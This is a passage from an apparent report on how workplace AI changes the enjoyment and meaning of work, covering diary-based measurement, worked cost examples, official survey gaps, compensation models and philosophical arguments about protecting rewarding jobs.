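Staff should rate both enjoyment and meaning. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) tested such questions for its time diary, the interviewing team advised always asking about meaning last. The ratings should also cover tasks that AI doesn't touch, since people in the Penn State experiment who had copied from AI found later work without it less satisfying. The formula for V adds up tasks as if their values were independent, so it captures this spillover only if someone measures every task again.

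### Putting a price on the ratings

To turn points into dollars, the employer can offer staff choices between two versions of their week, with different hours on each task and different pay, and see how their ratings predict what they choose. If E is how much more enjoyable a task is than free time, and M how much more meaningful, the value of an hour is

v = p_E · E + p_M · M

where p_E and p_M are the prices of one point for one hour. Suppose the choices imply prices of $2 for enjoyment and $1 for meaning. A task that people rate two points above free time on both scales is then worth $6 an hour to them, apart from their pay. A task one point below free time on both is worth −$3.

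Krueger and colleagues say that workers' trade-offs between pay and pleasant work could in principle supply such prices, but they chose not to calculate them because the method assumes that people choose rationally. An employer has to calculate them, because it needs to compare the loss of pleasant work with savings in dollars. It could skip the ratings and use only workers' choices between imaginary weeks, but making those choices is laborious, and few people would answer a new set every three months. Once the employer has the prices, it can keep tracking a dozen tasks through short diaries.

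### Introducing AI in stages

In most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, according to Bick and colleagues. Comparing users with colleagues who don't use it could mislead, because people who take up a tool early may be keener on it or may dislike the task it does.

To solve this problem, an employer with ten teams could draw lots to choose five that get AI in January, give it to the other five in July, and compare how V changes in the two groups over the first six months. It makes sense to draw lots for whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share deadlines and habits.

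The waiting teams aren't a perfect comparison, though. Suppose V falls by $80 a week per worker in the teams with AI and by $8 in the teams still waiting for it. Subtracting gives a loss of $72, which is correct if the $8 fall came from a busy season. But if the waiting teams became discouraged when they heard AI was coming, as Gans's model predicts, the deployment's full cost is $80. The employer should take its first measurements before it announces the deployment, because a sudden drop in the week of the announcement is unlikely to be seasonal.

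### A worked example

Suppose a company has 200 report writers and AI takes over eight hours of each writer's weekly drafting. The writers spend those hours checking instead. The table uses the invented prices above and shows ratings as points above or below free time.

| Task | Hours before | Hours after | Enjoyment | Meaning | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | 12 | +2 | +2 | $6 |
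| Checking | 5 | 13 | −1 | −1 | −$3 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

V falls from $105 to $33 a week per writer, a loss of $72 each, or $14,400 a week for all 200. Pay stays the same, and the company and its customers gain $20,000 a week, so the deployment is still worth $5,600 a week overall. The company's accounts would overstate that value by a factor of more than three.

An employer can find the break-even point without a survey. The deployment gains $20,000 a week and moves 1,600 hours of work, so it is worthwhile as long as the writers lose less than $12.50 for each hour moved. Here they lose $9. An employer should do this division first, because it shows whether diaries are needed. A gain of $100 an hour would clearly be larger than the loss of enjoyment, but if the gain were $5, the diaries could easily change the decision.

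A loss of $12.50 an hour would be high but not absurd. In the American choice experiment, independence and frequent chances to benefit society were together worth about 7.5 percent of pay. That is $90 a week for someone who earns $1,200. If all of that value came from the eight hours of drafting, it would amount to $11.25 an hour.

The result also depends on what happens to the saved time. If checking took only five of the eight hours and the writers rested for the other three without the manager noticing, each would lose $63 a week instead of $72, and the net gain would rise to $7,400.

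With 200 people, the estimate is fairly imprecise. Suppose the change in V varies between writers with a standard deviation of $100 a week. Comparing 100 writers who have AI with 100 who don't gives a 95 percent range for the average loss of roughly $44 to $100, or about $8,900 to $19,900 for the whole group, the top of which is just under the $20,000 gain. The true uncertainty is larger, because people in the same team tend to feel alike and the $20,000 is an estimate too. The company could reasonably say the deployment is probably worthwhile, but not that its net gain is $5,600.

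Eight hours each is also a lot. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Only 9 percent of workers said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If the company's 1,600 hours came from 80 writers who gave up drafting altogether, the total loss might be the same, but each of them would lose $180 a week, which an average over the whole staff would not show.

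The measurement is cheap by comparison. Three ten-minute diaries from each writer take 100 hours in total, which costs $3,000 a round at $30 an hour.

### What could make the answer wrong

**The loss can be counted twice.** Suppose the company raises each writer's pay by $72 a week to keep them, which costs $14,400 a week in total. If customers gain nothing, its profit rises by $5,600 a week. An analyst who subtracts the $14,400 of lost enjoyment from that profit gets −$8,800 and recommends cancelling a worthwhile project. The analyst has subtracted the raise from profit without adding it to what the writers gain. Adding it gives 5,600 + 14,400 − 14,400 = $5,600. Keeping profit, pay and V on separate lines prevents this mistake, as long as people are told to set pay aside when they answer the questions behind V. A general question about job satisfaction isn't enough, because a raise can improve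 the answer.

If half of the loss fades as the writers get used to checking, the loss falls to $7,200 a week and the net gain rises to $12,800. If that half fades steadily over the first year, the net gain averages $9,200 a week that year. Only repeated measurement can show whether the loss fades.

Krueger and colleagues describe research in which people's life satisfaction recovered fully within two years of a moderate disability, but only partly after a severe one. They suggest people stop paying attention to a change once it is no longer new, and find other things to do. But they doubt people always return to a fixed level of happiness. Someone who permanently swaps time with friends for time in traffic can expect to be permanently less happy. Swapping drafting for checking looks more like that trade than like a single piece of bad news, so an employer shouldn't assume the loss will fade.

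People can also seem to adapt when only their use of the scale has changed. After a year of checking, a writer might give four points to an hour that would once have earned two. Krueger and colleagues propose the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. It avoids much of this problem because it depends on which feeling is strongest, not on the numbers people attach to it. If negative feelings dominate 10 percent of drafting time and 30 percent of checking time, the deployment adds 1.6 unpleasant hours to each writer's week. But the U-index would not register a fall from delight to mild contentment, which may be most of what a keen writer loses.

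People tend to choose work they like, so report writers probably enjoy drafting more than most people do, and the company should use its own writers' ratings rather than a national average. It also needs to keep track of writers who quit. Suppose the 20 writers who mind most each lose $20 an hour and leave, while the other 180 lose about $7.80 an hour on average. A survey of only those who stayed, scaled up to 200 people, would put the weekly loss at about $12,400 instead of $14,400.

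If the company replaces the 20 people who left with people who like checking, its later surveys will look better still. Part of that improvement is real, because the new recruits don't mind the work. But those who left may now have worse jobs, or none. The company, or a statistical office working with it, should send them the same diary for at least a year and record their pay. For anyone still out of work, the loss includes their wages and F, the value of having a job at all.

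**Fear of losing the job.** In the British survey by Zhou and colleagues, 34 percent of people who felt secure in their jobs always felt they were doing useful work, compared with 20 percent of those who thought they might lose their job within a year. Insecurity may well make work less rewarding, and if AI causes it, it counts as a harm of the deployment. A guarantee of employment might remove that harm, but it wouldn't help someone who is bored by checking AI output. A survey about the deployment should therefore ask about job security separately.

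Frightened workers may also exaggerate how much they hate the new work, hoping to stop the deployment, or say they love it to look adaptable. It would help if outside researchers collected the diaries and showed the employer only averages, and if the employer promised no layoffs during the trial. The diary should ask what people did yesterday and how they felt, not what they think of AI.

People usually want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Suppose the writers would pay $5 an hour to keep drafting instead of checking, but would want $15 an hour to agree to the switch. Their weekly loss is $8,000 by the first measure, and the deployment gains $12,000 overall. By the second measure, their loss is $24,000 and the deployment loses $4,000.

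Part of the gap exists because people can't pay more than they can afford but can ask for more, and part because people dislike losses. Better surveys can narrow it by using real offers instead of imaginary ones, and by having writers choose between two new schedules instead of asking them to give up their present one. The rest depends partly on whether the drafting is the writers' to sell or the company's to reassign, which nobody can settle with a survey. The company should work out both figures. If both are below $12.50 an hour, the question of whose work it is doesn't affect the result.

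Instead of surveying its staff, an employer could save money by having a language model answer as if it were them. Ranjit and colleagues rated thousands of tasks this way. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, they report that adding GPT-4o's ratings to those of real workers raised a standard measure of agreement between raters by 0.108. When they shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, so nearly three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on which task the model was rating. The rest was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence for a decision about 200 people.

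Errors of about a point can cancel out over thousands of tasks, but the company's answer depends on only two. If the model overrated drafting by one point on both scales, the estimated loss would be $4,800 a week too high, an error equal to most of the net gain. Worse, the model would be given the same description, "drafts reports", before and after the deployment, so its ratings couldn't show that drafting had become less enjoyable. Simulated ratings might help an employer decide which tasks to ask people about first, but the employer would still need to ask them.

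### When the measures disagree

Feelings, meaning, life satisfaction and willingness to pay measure different things, so they will sometimes point in different directions.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings at the time | How pleasant each hour is | Purpose, pride and status |
| Reported meaning | Whether the hour seemed worthwhile | Tedium and stress |
| Life satisfaction | Everything, including pay and home life | Small changes at work |
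| Willingness to pay | What people would trade for money | Effects they don't foresee |

Life satisfaction is the least useful measure for judging a single deployment. The writers' loss of $72 a week is 6 percent of a $1,200 wage. If doubling someone's income raised their life satisfaction by half a point on a ten-point scale, a 6 percent pay cut would lower it by about 0.04 points. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap six times as large. So if a company finds no change in life satisfaction, it has learned almost nothing about whether the work got worse.

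A rise in life satisfaction can also be misleading. Stevenson shows that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries are more likely to feel that their lives have an important purpose. The difference in purpose disappears once researchers account for religion. If the company shares its savings as a bonus, the writers may become more satisfied with their lives but still find their work empty.

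Job satisfaction has a similar problem as a measure. Korean workers who had saved more time with AI reported larger gains in satisfaction, even when their output hadn't changed. They may have been glad of the rest, which is a real benefit, but their higher satisfaction doesn't show that they liked the work that was left.

Feelings and meaning can move in opposite directions, as they did when people in the Penn State experiment copied from AI. Whether the change is a net gain then depends on how much people care about each. Suppose AI makes a task one point more enjoyable and one and a half points less meaningful. For the report writers, who value a point of enjoyment at $2 an hour and a point of meaning at $1, the task is worth 50 cents an hour more. For a speechwriter who values enjoyment at $1 and meaning at $2, it is worth $2 an hour less.

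Willingness to pay may also conflict with the diaries. Krueger and colleagues argue that people choose by how they expect to feel, and that these expectations come from the same general beliefs that make answers to general questions unreliable. The writers might say in January that they would pay $9 an hour to avoid checking, then report in their July diaries that they enjoy it as much as drafting. The company should then offer them the same choices again. Writers who would still pay the $9 after six months of checking must value something that the enjoyment ratings don't record, perhaps the skill or the authorship, and the company should count it. If they would no longer pay, they probably guessed wrong in January about how checking would feel.

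I would base the verdict on the choices of people who have done both kinds of work, because those choices are measured in dollars and let each person weigh enjoyment against meaning. I would use the diaries as a check. If, even after six months, one measure puts the loss above the break-even point and the other puts it below, I would conclude that the study hasn't settled the matter. Krueger and colleagues likewise told their critics in *Rejoinder* (2009) that they had never meant their method to cover every aspect of well-being.

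An employer should ask the same questions each time, whichever ones it chooses. Zhou and colleagues cite a review that found 28 scales for meaningful work in 56 studies, most of them used only a few times, which makes it very hard to compare the loss of meaning measured in one study with that in another.

### What official surveys leave out

Few employers will do all this themselves, but a statistical office could at least supply the prices and tell a company whether its writers' feelings are unusual. Much of the data needed already exists, but it is spread across different surveys.

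The American Time Use Survey asks a national sample to describe the previous day. In 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021, it included a well-being module that asked how people had felt during a few of their activities and how meaningful those activities were. FlowingData's *Feelings at Work* (2022) used the module's data to compare broad occupational groups. Lawyers and other legal workers reported a lot of stress and sadness and little happiness or meaning, while construction workers and people in personal care, such as hairdressers, reported the opposite. But the diary treats a stretch of paid work as one activity, so it can't be used to compare how people feel while drafting and while checking. The module also last ran in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

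In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for comments on new questions about AI for the American Time Use Survey. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that they are due to run for two years from January 2027. They would be the first federal questions to link people's use of AI to a detailed record of their day. According to the notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), the questions will identify whether people have used AI, for which tasks, how use varies between groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure, but the notice doesn't mention how people felt during that time.

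The smallest useful addition would be to run the well-being module again alongside the AI questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept the module identical in 2012, 2013 and 2021, so new answers would be comparable with those from before generative AI. For any period of paid work in the module, the interviewer would also need to ask what the main task was and whether the person used AI for it. Because each person is interviewed only once, the results would show how work with AI feels compared with work without it, but not how anyone's job had changed.

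European surveys measure the quality of jobs more than how workers spend their hours. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) rates job quality on seven dimensions, including earnings, work intensity, and skills and discretion. Eurofound reports that more than 80 percent of workers in the EU find their work useful and have the feeling of work well done. These answers are about the whole job, so a programmer who has lost the coding but still builds useful software could truthfully give the same answer as before. Three extra questions would catch much of the change: which task AI has affected most, whether the worker now spends more or less time on it, and whether they would like to spend more or less. The latest round of the British survey was the first to ask about meaning, so repeating those questions unchanged would give Britain its first measure of the trend.

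O*NET, the US database of occupations, has the opposite strengths. It lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations and records how often people do them, but "daily" could mean ten minutes or seven hours, and the task lists don't show whether anyone likes the work. Adding hours, enjoyment and meaning would let researchers use workers' ratings instead of the language model ratings they use now. A rating of pointlessness might be worth adding too. A single statement might be enough for it, because Ghia and colleagues found that their five statements mostly measured one thing.

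The quickest improvement may be to add a question to the survey that Bick and colleagues use, which already records AI use task by task. Asking workers whether they would rather spend more or less time on each task would show, on a national scale, whether people are using AI for the work they like.

Members of Congress also want better data on AI and jobs, mainly for other reasons. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) says the AI DATA Act would update several federal surveys, including the time-use survey, to track how AI affects hiring, wages, skills and job mobility. The Office of Senator Young recommends asking employers about the occupations and wages of people who leave, and starting a new group in the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows young Americans for years. If that group answered the well-being questions every time, researchers could see how people felt about their work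 before AI arrived and what happened to those who quit, which a one-off interview misses.

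## Should people keep work they value when a machine could do it more cheaply?

An employer that knows what its writers would lose to a machine still has to decide whether to keep them writing. If the machine would save more than the writers would lose, the savings could compensate them and leave everyone better off. Korinek and Juelfs work out when such compensation is possible.

### The payment that would replace a job

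Their model includes a quantity z, the yearly payment that would leave a worker exactly as well off without her job as with it:

U(T + z, 0, 0) = U(T + wℓ, ℓ, a)

U is her well-being, which depends on her income, her hours of work and what she gets from work besides pay. On the right, she works ℓ hours, earns wℓ, has other income T and gets the other benefits of work, a. On the left, she doesn't work, gets none of those benefits and receives z instead of her pay.

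If she works by choice, z is more than zero, because otherwise she would already have quit. It is less than her pay if she would rather have the same money without working, and more than her pay if she would rather have the same money and work.

Suppose two workers each earn $50,000 a year. A machine that could replace either of them costs $10,000 a year and produces work worth $15,000 a year more than the worker it replaces. Automating one job therefore frees $55,000 a year, which is the $50,000 in pay plus the $15,000 of extra output, minus the $10,000 for the machine.

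The first worker has a z of $30,000. If she gets $40,000 a year to leave, she is $10,000 better off, and the firm and its customers still have $15,000 to share. The second worker has a z of $60,000, so even the whole $55,000 wouldn't make up for losing her job. Automating her job causes a net loss of $5,000 a year, even though the machine is far cheaper and does better work.

For some people z doesn't exist, because no amount of money could replace what their work means to them. These people are hard to identify, even from Jacobs's survey, because its offers stopped at 120 percent of salary.

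Korinek and Juelfs suggest that most workers have a z below their pay, and cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide are not engaged in their work. The Gallup finding is weak evidence, since a bored employee may still dread having no job. Jacobs's survey is better evidence, because about three quarters of workers said they would leave their jobs for their full salary or less.

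The first worker gains only if somebody actually pays her. If the firm dismisses her and keeps the $55,000, she is the equivalent of $30,000 a year worse off, even though the firm could have compensated her. But z is calculated on the assumption that she never works again. If she finds a job she likes equally well at $45,000, she needs only $5,000 a year in compensation.

### Working when nobody needs the output

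Korinek and Juelfs also ask who should go on working if machines become so good that human work adds nothing to output. If work were only a burden, the answer would be nobody. But some people like working, and in the model they should continue if

α · x′(0) > v′(1)

Here α is how much benefit besides pay a person gets from each hour of work, and x′(0) is how much she values the first bit of that benefit. The right-hand side, v′(1), is the value of the first bit of leisure she gives up when all her time is free. Her productivity doesn't appear in the condition.

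For example, someone might get $12 worth of pleasure from her first hour of furniture-making each week and give up leisure worth $8. She should make furniture even if nobody wants what she makes. Each additional hour gives her less pleasure and takes up free time that is worth more to her, so she might stop at ten hours a week.

This doesn't require anyone to employ her. She could live on a share of what the machines produce and make chairs unpaid. The same might be true of the worker with a z of $60,000. If she could keep doing her old work unpaid and enjoy it just as much, $50,000 a year would fully compensate her, and the firm could pay that and have $5,000 left over. Her z is higher than her pay only because she expects to lose the work's other benefits with the job.

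However, the model assumes that α stays the same when the output becomes worthless. That is plausible for someone who enjoys planing wood, but much less plausible for a nurse who finds her work meaningful because her patients need her. The refugees in Bangladesh who did their job unpaid gained almost nothing from it. So the result applies better to enjoyment than to the meaning people get from being useful.

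### When a subsidy makes sense

People may also work too much or too little because they ignore some effects of their work. A job can benefit others by bringing people together or making society more stable, or harm them by adding to traffic. People can also misjudge how work affects them. Korinek and Juelfs describe a man who drifts through lonely days but would be happier in a job with regular hours and colleagues. They describe another who thinks he needs his work but would be happier spending more time with his family.

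Their rule for the best subsidy, in simplified form, is

subsidy = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker perceives)

All three terms are the dollar value of one more hour of work, excluding pay. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $3 to other people and $5 to her, but she thinks it is worth only $1 to her. The subsidy should be 3 + (5 − 1) = $7 an hour. If she instead thinks it is worth $10, the rule gives 3 + (5 − 10) = −$2, a tax of $2 an hour.

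If a worker knows how much she enjoys her job, that enjoyment doesn't justify any subsidy, because she takes it into account when deciding what pay to accept. This reasoning doesn't apply when pay can't adjust, as with the designer on a fixed pay scale, so the rule leaves out some of the best reasons for concern about automation.

Korinek and Juelfs propose a rule that they doubt governments could apply well, since people disagree about what work does for them and for society. Even when work has a real benefit, there may be a cheaper way to provide it. A club, for example, might relieve loneliness for less money than a job. They think it may be right to support jobs for people who want them during a transition, but conjecture that in the long run society would do better to provide the benefits of work by other means. They are hopeful because many retirees do well without work, and they think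 new customs and institutions could help other people do the same.

### Can people get the same things elsewhere?

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four good things that people get from work and can't simply buy with their wages: becoming excellent at something, contributing to other people's lives, being part of a community, and earning recognition. *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, a short summary of their argument, says that people who are out of work for a long time probably miss these things as well as the money. Gheaus and Herzog therefore argue that a labour market can be unjust even if everyone earns enough, because some people may have no chance of getting these four things.

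Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that work is bad and that people should welcome its automation. Scripter explains that Danaher's complaints include hierarchy and a lack of autonomy. An earlier paper, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), argues that people already find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would find more there if they didn't have to spend so much time earning a living.

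In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider the benefits of work one at a time, imagining a world where machines do most paid and unpaid work and everyone has a guaranteed income. People there could still develop their talents through sport, find community among friends, and find meaning in religion, art or politics. Gheaus and Herzog accept part of this point, since they would worry less about who gets the goods of work if people spent much less time working.

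Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think that contributing to society is different. They don't count cheering up a depressed friend with a round of golf as a social contribution, because it doesn't meet the needs of strangers. Building houses for fun wouldn't count either, because anyone who needed a house could get one from the robots.

They don't conclude that people should keep the work, though. They argue that contribution matters now because people depend on one another. If machines met nearly everyone's needs, people might reasonably stop basing their self-respect on being useful, and anyone who slowed automation for their sake could be imposing today's values on them.

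This may be right about a distant future, but it doesn't help someone whose work AI takes over now. Most people around her still contribute through their jobs, and she has good reason to want to do the same. *Good Work* similarly argues that many people want to spend some of their time doing good for others, and that this may be enough to make work a real good in their lives if it isn't otherwise bad.

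Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that people would still need to care for children and old people, because this work requires feelings that robots don't have. They treat it mainly as a burden that men and women should share equally. But British carers find their work unusually meaningful, so caring might also be people's best remaining chance to be useful.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu describes two dangers that Danaher sees in automation. In the severance problem, people's actions have less effect on the world and so give them less sense of achievement. In the agency problem, people have fewer chances to do something of value for others. Both could affect voluntary work too. A volunteer who teaches adults to read may feel less needed if an AI tutor does it better.

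Wages get people to turn up to work, but Marinescu warns that nothing similar would push them toward the activities that make life worth living. Someone with a free afternoon might watch television instead of joining a choir.

### Do people want work only because they have to?

According to Scripter, the philosopher Michael Cholbi regards the desire for work as an "adaptive preference". People form such preferences to suit limited options, as a long-term prisoner may come to cherish the prison routine. If people can get status and company mainly through jobs, their desire for jobs isn't surprising.

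History gives some support to the idea that a meaningful life need not center on work. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind describes an ancient Theban law that barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan ignoble. Today, only 25 percent of people surveyed in 17 advanced economies mentioned their occupation or career when asked what made their lives meaningful.

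If Cholbi is right, the worker with a z of $60,000 might have had a much lower z if she had grown up in a society with better alternatives. But she could still be right about what losing her job would do to her now. A prisoner who should never have been locked up may still suffer badly on release if he has come to depend on the routine. Cholbi also accepts that displaced workers will face real losses in the near future and thinks policymakers should take these into account.

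### Why some people can't simply switch

Scripter argues that people like Danaher pay too little attention to the lives workers have already built. The meaning of an activity depends partly on the society around it. In a country where most people have jobs and judge one another by them, someone without a job may feel like a failure even with plenty of good things to do.

A commitment to a craft grows over years of training and practice, and people can't transfer it to something else just by deciding to. Scripter gives the example of a displaced designer who might find music or sport meaningful in principle but has neither the training nor the interest, and calls this the "accessibility problem".

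Suppose two designers lose the same job and receive full pay for life. One had drifted into design and is soon happy restoring boats. The other had wanted to be a designer since childhood and never finds anything else she cares about. Both have the same opportunities, but only the second has lost something she can't replace.

Scripter offers philosophical reasons and examples rather than measurements, so it isn't clear how many people are like the second designer. Scripter also accepts that people can form new commitments, though some may need a long time and others may never manage it. The argument is also about unemployment, and a programmer like Smith still has a job. That may make the change easier to bear, but Smith also has to spend every day beside the work that AI took over.

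### Chess and decompilation

Optimists often point to chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs have since become far stronger than human players, yet millions of people still play.

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, use the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles to explain why this kind of activity can survive. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Similarly, a chess player could win by copying a computer's moves, but that would defeat the purpose of playing.

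The hobby of decompiling video games has fared worse. Hobbyists take a finished game and work out source code that would produce it, which used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, AI could do much of this work. TechSpot explained that month in *Decompilation on Steroids* that the task suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the result against the original. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media.

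These hobbyists were unpaid, so they didn't lose an income. But people wanted what they made, and a game needs decompiling only once. If someone with an AI agent finishes decompiling a game first, a volunteer who has spent two years on it has much less reason to continue. Chess players don't have this problem, because two friends can still play each other however many games computers play.

A ban on AI like the one in chess would have been hard for the hobbyists to enforce, since it may not be possible to tell from finished code who wrote it. It also wouldn't have stopped outsiders from publishing their own versions, and it would have turned a useful project into a contest, which some volunteers might not have wanted. The site's closure shows that moving from paid work to a hobby doesn't always protect people from AI, though one closure doesn't show that the whole hobby is dying. People who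 mainly wanted the source code may be delighted.

Most paid work is more like decompilation than chess, because customers want the product and don't care how hard it was to make. A writer who loves choosing words can still write at home after her firm has automated her job. But if she mainly loved having readers who needed her reports, she will probably feel more like the hobbyists.

*All Play and No Work?* argues that AI especially threatens research and art. If AI can do them better, people have less incentive to learn how, and those who continue may find their work less meaningful merely because the AI exists, as in Gans's model. Cordasco and Véliz are more hopeful about people who enjoy the activity for itself, and compare them to a mountaineer who still likes climbing even though a helicopter could take her to the top.

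### Would a protected job still be worth having?

Suppose a government lets companies develop AI but stops them from using it where it would replace people. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this would fail to protect workers' self-esteem, because the workers would know why they still had jobs.

One of their examples is a janitor who doesn't much like cleaning but is proud of supporting his family. If he knows that a machine could clean better and that the state could support his family out of the savings, he may feel he is receiving charity. Another is a radiologist who is proud of catching cancer early. If a machine catches more cancers, her continued work harms the patients she wants to help, and she might even feel obliged to campaign for the machine.

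Workers could protect their pride by persuading themselves that the machine is worse than it is. Cordasco and Véliz reject this because it relies on false beliefs, and compare it to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Few people would want to feel proud of a surgical career that happened only in the tank.

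Cordasco and Véliz's argument is convincing about the radiologist but less convincing about the janitor. Many farmers depend on subsidies and are still proud of farming. The refugees who gained from paid work had jobs that researchers had created for an experiment. They may have thought the information they collected was useful, though, and no machine was available to do the work better. Cordasco and Véliz have no data on how people feel in jobs that exist only because a government has restricted AI.

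They accept that someone who enjoys a task for itself could go on enjoying it in a protected job. Protection is therefore more likely to work for an illustrator who likes drawing than for a radiologist who wants to save lives. Protecting the illustrator's job also does less harm, since a slightly worse picture rarely hurts anyone.

They also consider halting AI development altogether, so that nobody would learn that a machine could do better. They reject this because rival countries wouldn't agree to it and because it would sacrifice too many other benefits, including relief for the many people who dislike their jobs.

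### Who would pay to protect it?

If people keep work that a machine could do more cheaply, somebody has to pay the difference. Suppose a lawyer drafts 300 wills a year at $400 each, and a machine could do them equally well for $100. She could find other work at the same pay, but she would lose enjoyment she values at $20,000 a year. Protecting her work costs her clients $90,000 a year. They could pay her $20,000 a year to give it up and still save $70,000 between them.

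If the machine's price were $350, protecting her work would cost her clients only $15,000, which is less than she would lose. Even then, it may be unfair to make the clients pay, because they came for a will and never agreed to pay for her enjoyment. Protection is even harder to justify when it leads to a worse diagnosis.

Sometimes customers are happy to pay for a person to do the work. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people want a human to do even if a machine could do it as well, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs need no protection from the state, but there may not be many of them. They survive only if customers can tell human work from machine work, still prefer a human when the machine has a better record, and can afford one.

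Protecting rewarding work could also help people who are already doing well. Carers may find their work as meaningful as lawyers and doctors do, but most carers lack powerful professional bodies, so lawyers and doctors might well get protection first.

Korinek and Juelfs note that Americans near the top of the income scale consume about four times as much as those near the bottom. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, a common assumption in economics, then a dollar is worth 4² = 16 times as much to the poorer person. Protecting a task that a well-off lawyer values at $1,000 would then do more harm than good if it cost poor clients more than $62.50 in total. The same calculation favours protecting the work of a poorly paid carer when it mainly benefits rich clients. The figure of 16 depends heavily on the assumption, but who pays would matter under almost any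 version of it.

A general slowdown of automation would have another unfair effect. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns report that in the United States, Black workers are 39 percent more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers 27 percent more likely. Machines could take over many of the most dangerous jobs, so a policy that delayed all automation to save pleasant work would keep people in these jobs longer.

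### Should the state take sides?

Many liberal philosophers think a government should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. If it pays people to go on painting, it favours those who love their work over those who would rather spend the time with their children. The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote that people want meaningful work, but he left it out of the basic goods that a just society must distribute fairly. Susskind thinks including meaningful work would have broken Rawls's commitment to neutrality.

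Susskind argues that AI will make neutrality very hard to maintain. If the market stops providing enough meaningful jobs, a government will either favour work by creating them or favour other sources of meaning, such as family and community, by not doing so. Rawls himself later wrote that a lack of meaningful work destroys people's self-respect, and suggested that society might have to act as an employer of last resort.

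A defender of neutrality could reply that a government may help some ways of life more than others, so long as this isn't its reason for acting. Susskind calls this weak neutrality. For example, a government could refuse to create jobs because they cost too much. But Susskind expects AI to undermine even weak neutrality, because people can't make a full case for a guaranteed job over a guaranteed income without saying something about what makes a life good.

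This seems too pessimistic, at least for some kinds of help. The designer on the fixed pay scale would have taken a pay cut to keep drawing, and her firm would have agreed. A government that made such deals easier would give both what they wanted, without having to decide whether drawing is a better way to live. The neutrality objection is stronger against subsidies for benefits that workers don't notice, because officials would have to claim to know better than the workers.

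Althorpe and Finneron-Burns use a similar idea to criticize the way things are now. If people can find community or develop their talents only through a job, society already favours those who like having one. This is a good reason to offer more opportunities outside work, but not to take rewarding work away from people who already have it.

### Earlier generations lost their crafts too

Handloom weavers lost their trade to machines, and hardly anyone today wishes cloth were still expensive. Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that 63.5 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. It may seem odd to protect illustrators and programmers now when nobody protected the earlier workers whose jobs disappeared.

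But the weavers' losses were real, and it would have been fairer to compensate them. That nobody did is a poor reason to treat illustrators the same way. People who will get cheaper pictures from AI could afford to share some of what they save.

The changes may also come faster this time. The job titles in that research changed over 78 years, nearly two working lives, so many people could finish their careers in the trade they had learned. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who contrasts getting used to the washing machine and the dishwasher one at a time with going through a century of progress in five years. Scripter uses "meaning whack" for the sudden loss of something that gave a person's life meaning, and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of activity or role. Rapid automation could cause both at once, leaving a worker with little time to adjust and no similar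 job to move to.

If the problem is how quickly AI displaces people, older workers have the best claim to help. Suppose every illustrator displaced by AI loses enjoyment worth $20,000 a year until they retire or find something they like equally well. A 55-year-old who never finds it and retires at 65 loses $200,000. A 25-year-old who settles into another career after two years loses $40,000, and a child who hasn't yet chosen a career may lose nothing. That is a reason to let today's illustrators keep some of their work for a while, but it doesn't justify training new ones for jobs that would exist only if machines were banned from doing them.

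## What can employers, designers and governments do?

An employer of illustrators could leave some of the drawing to them without waiting for a new law, by choosing a different AI tool or using the same one differently. Unions and governments matter more where one employer can't act alone, for example because its rivals wouldn't follow.

### Keeping people as authors

AI tools often start by producing a complete draft, which leaves the person to correct it. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* proposes several alternatives. Writing software could ask workers for their own two or three main ideas first, offer several outlines instead of one finished text, and let them accept or reject each sentence. Design software could let people switch AI on or off for each stage, such as brainstorming or polishing. A designer could mark a stage "I want to do this part myself", and the AI would only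 make suggestions there.

Ranjit and colleagues haven't tested these proposals, but experiments support the idea behind them. In the Penn State study, people who drafted first and then used AI found the work about as meaningful as people who had no AI. In a poetry-writing study by Jack McGuire, David De Cremer and Tim Van de Cruys (2024), people who edited an AI's poem were less creative than those who wrote alone, but the gap disappeared when people composed the poem with the AI. The study measured creativity rather than enjoyment, but it suggests that employers can keep people as authors without accepting worse work.

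The main drawback is the time it takes. At $30 an hour, a fifteen-minute sketch costs the employer $7.50. That may be worth paying for a slogan but not for a memo that nobody wants to write, so the worker should be able to skip the sketch.

### Making the choice a real one

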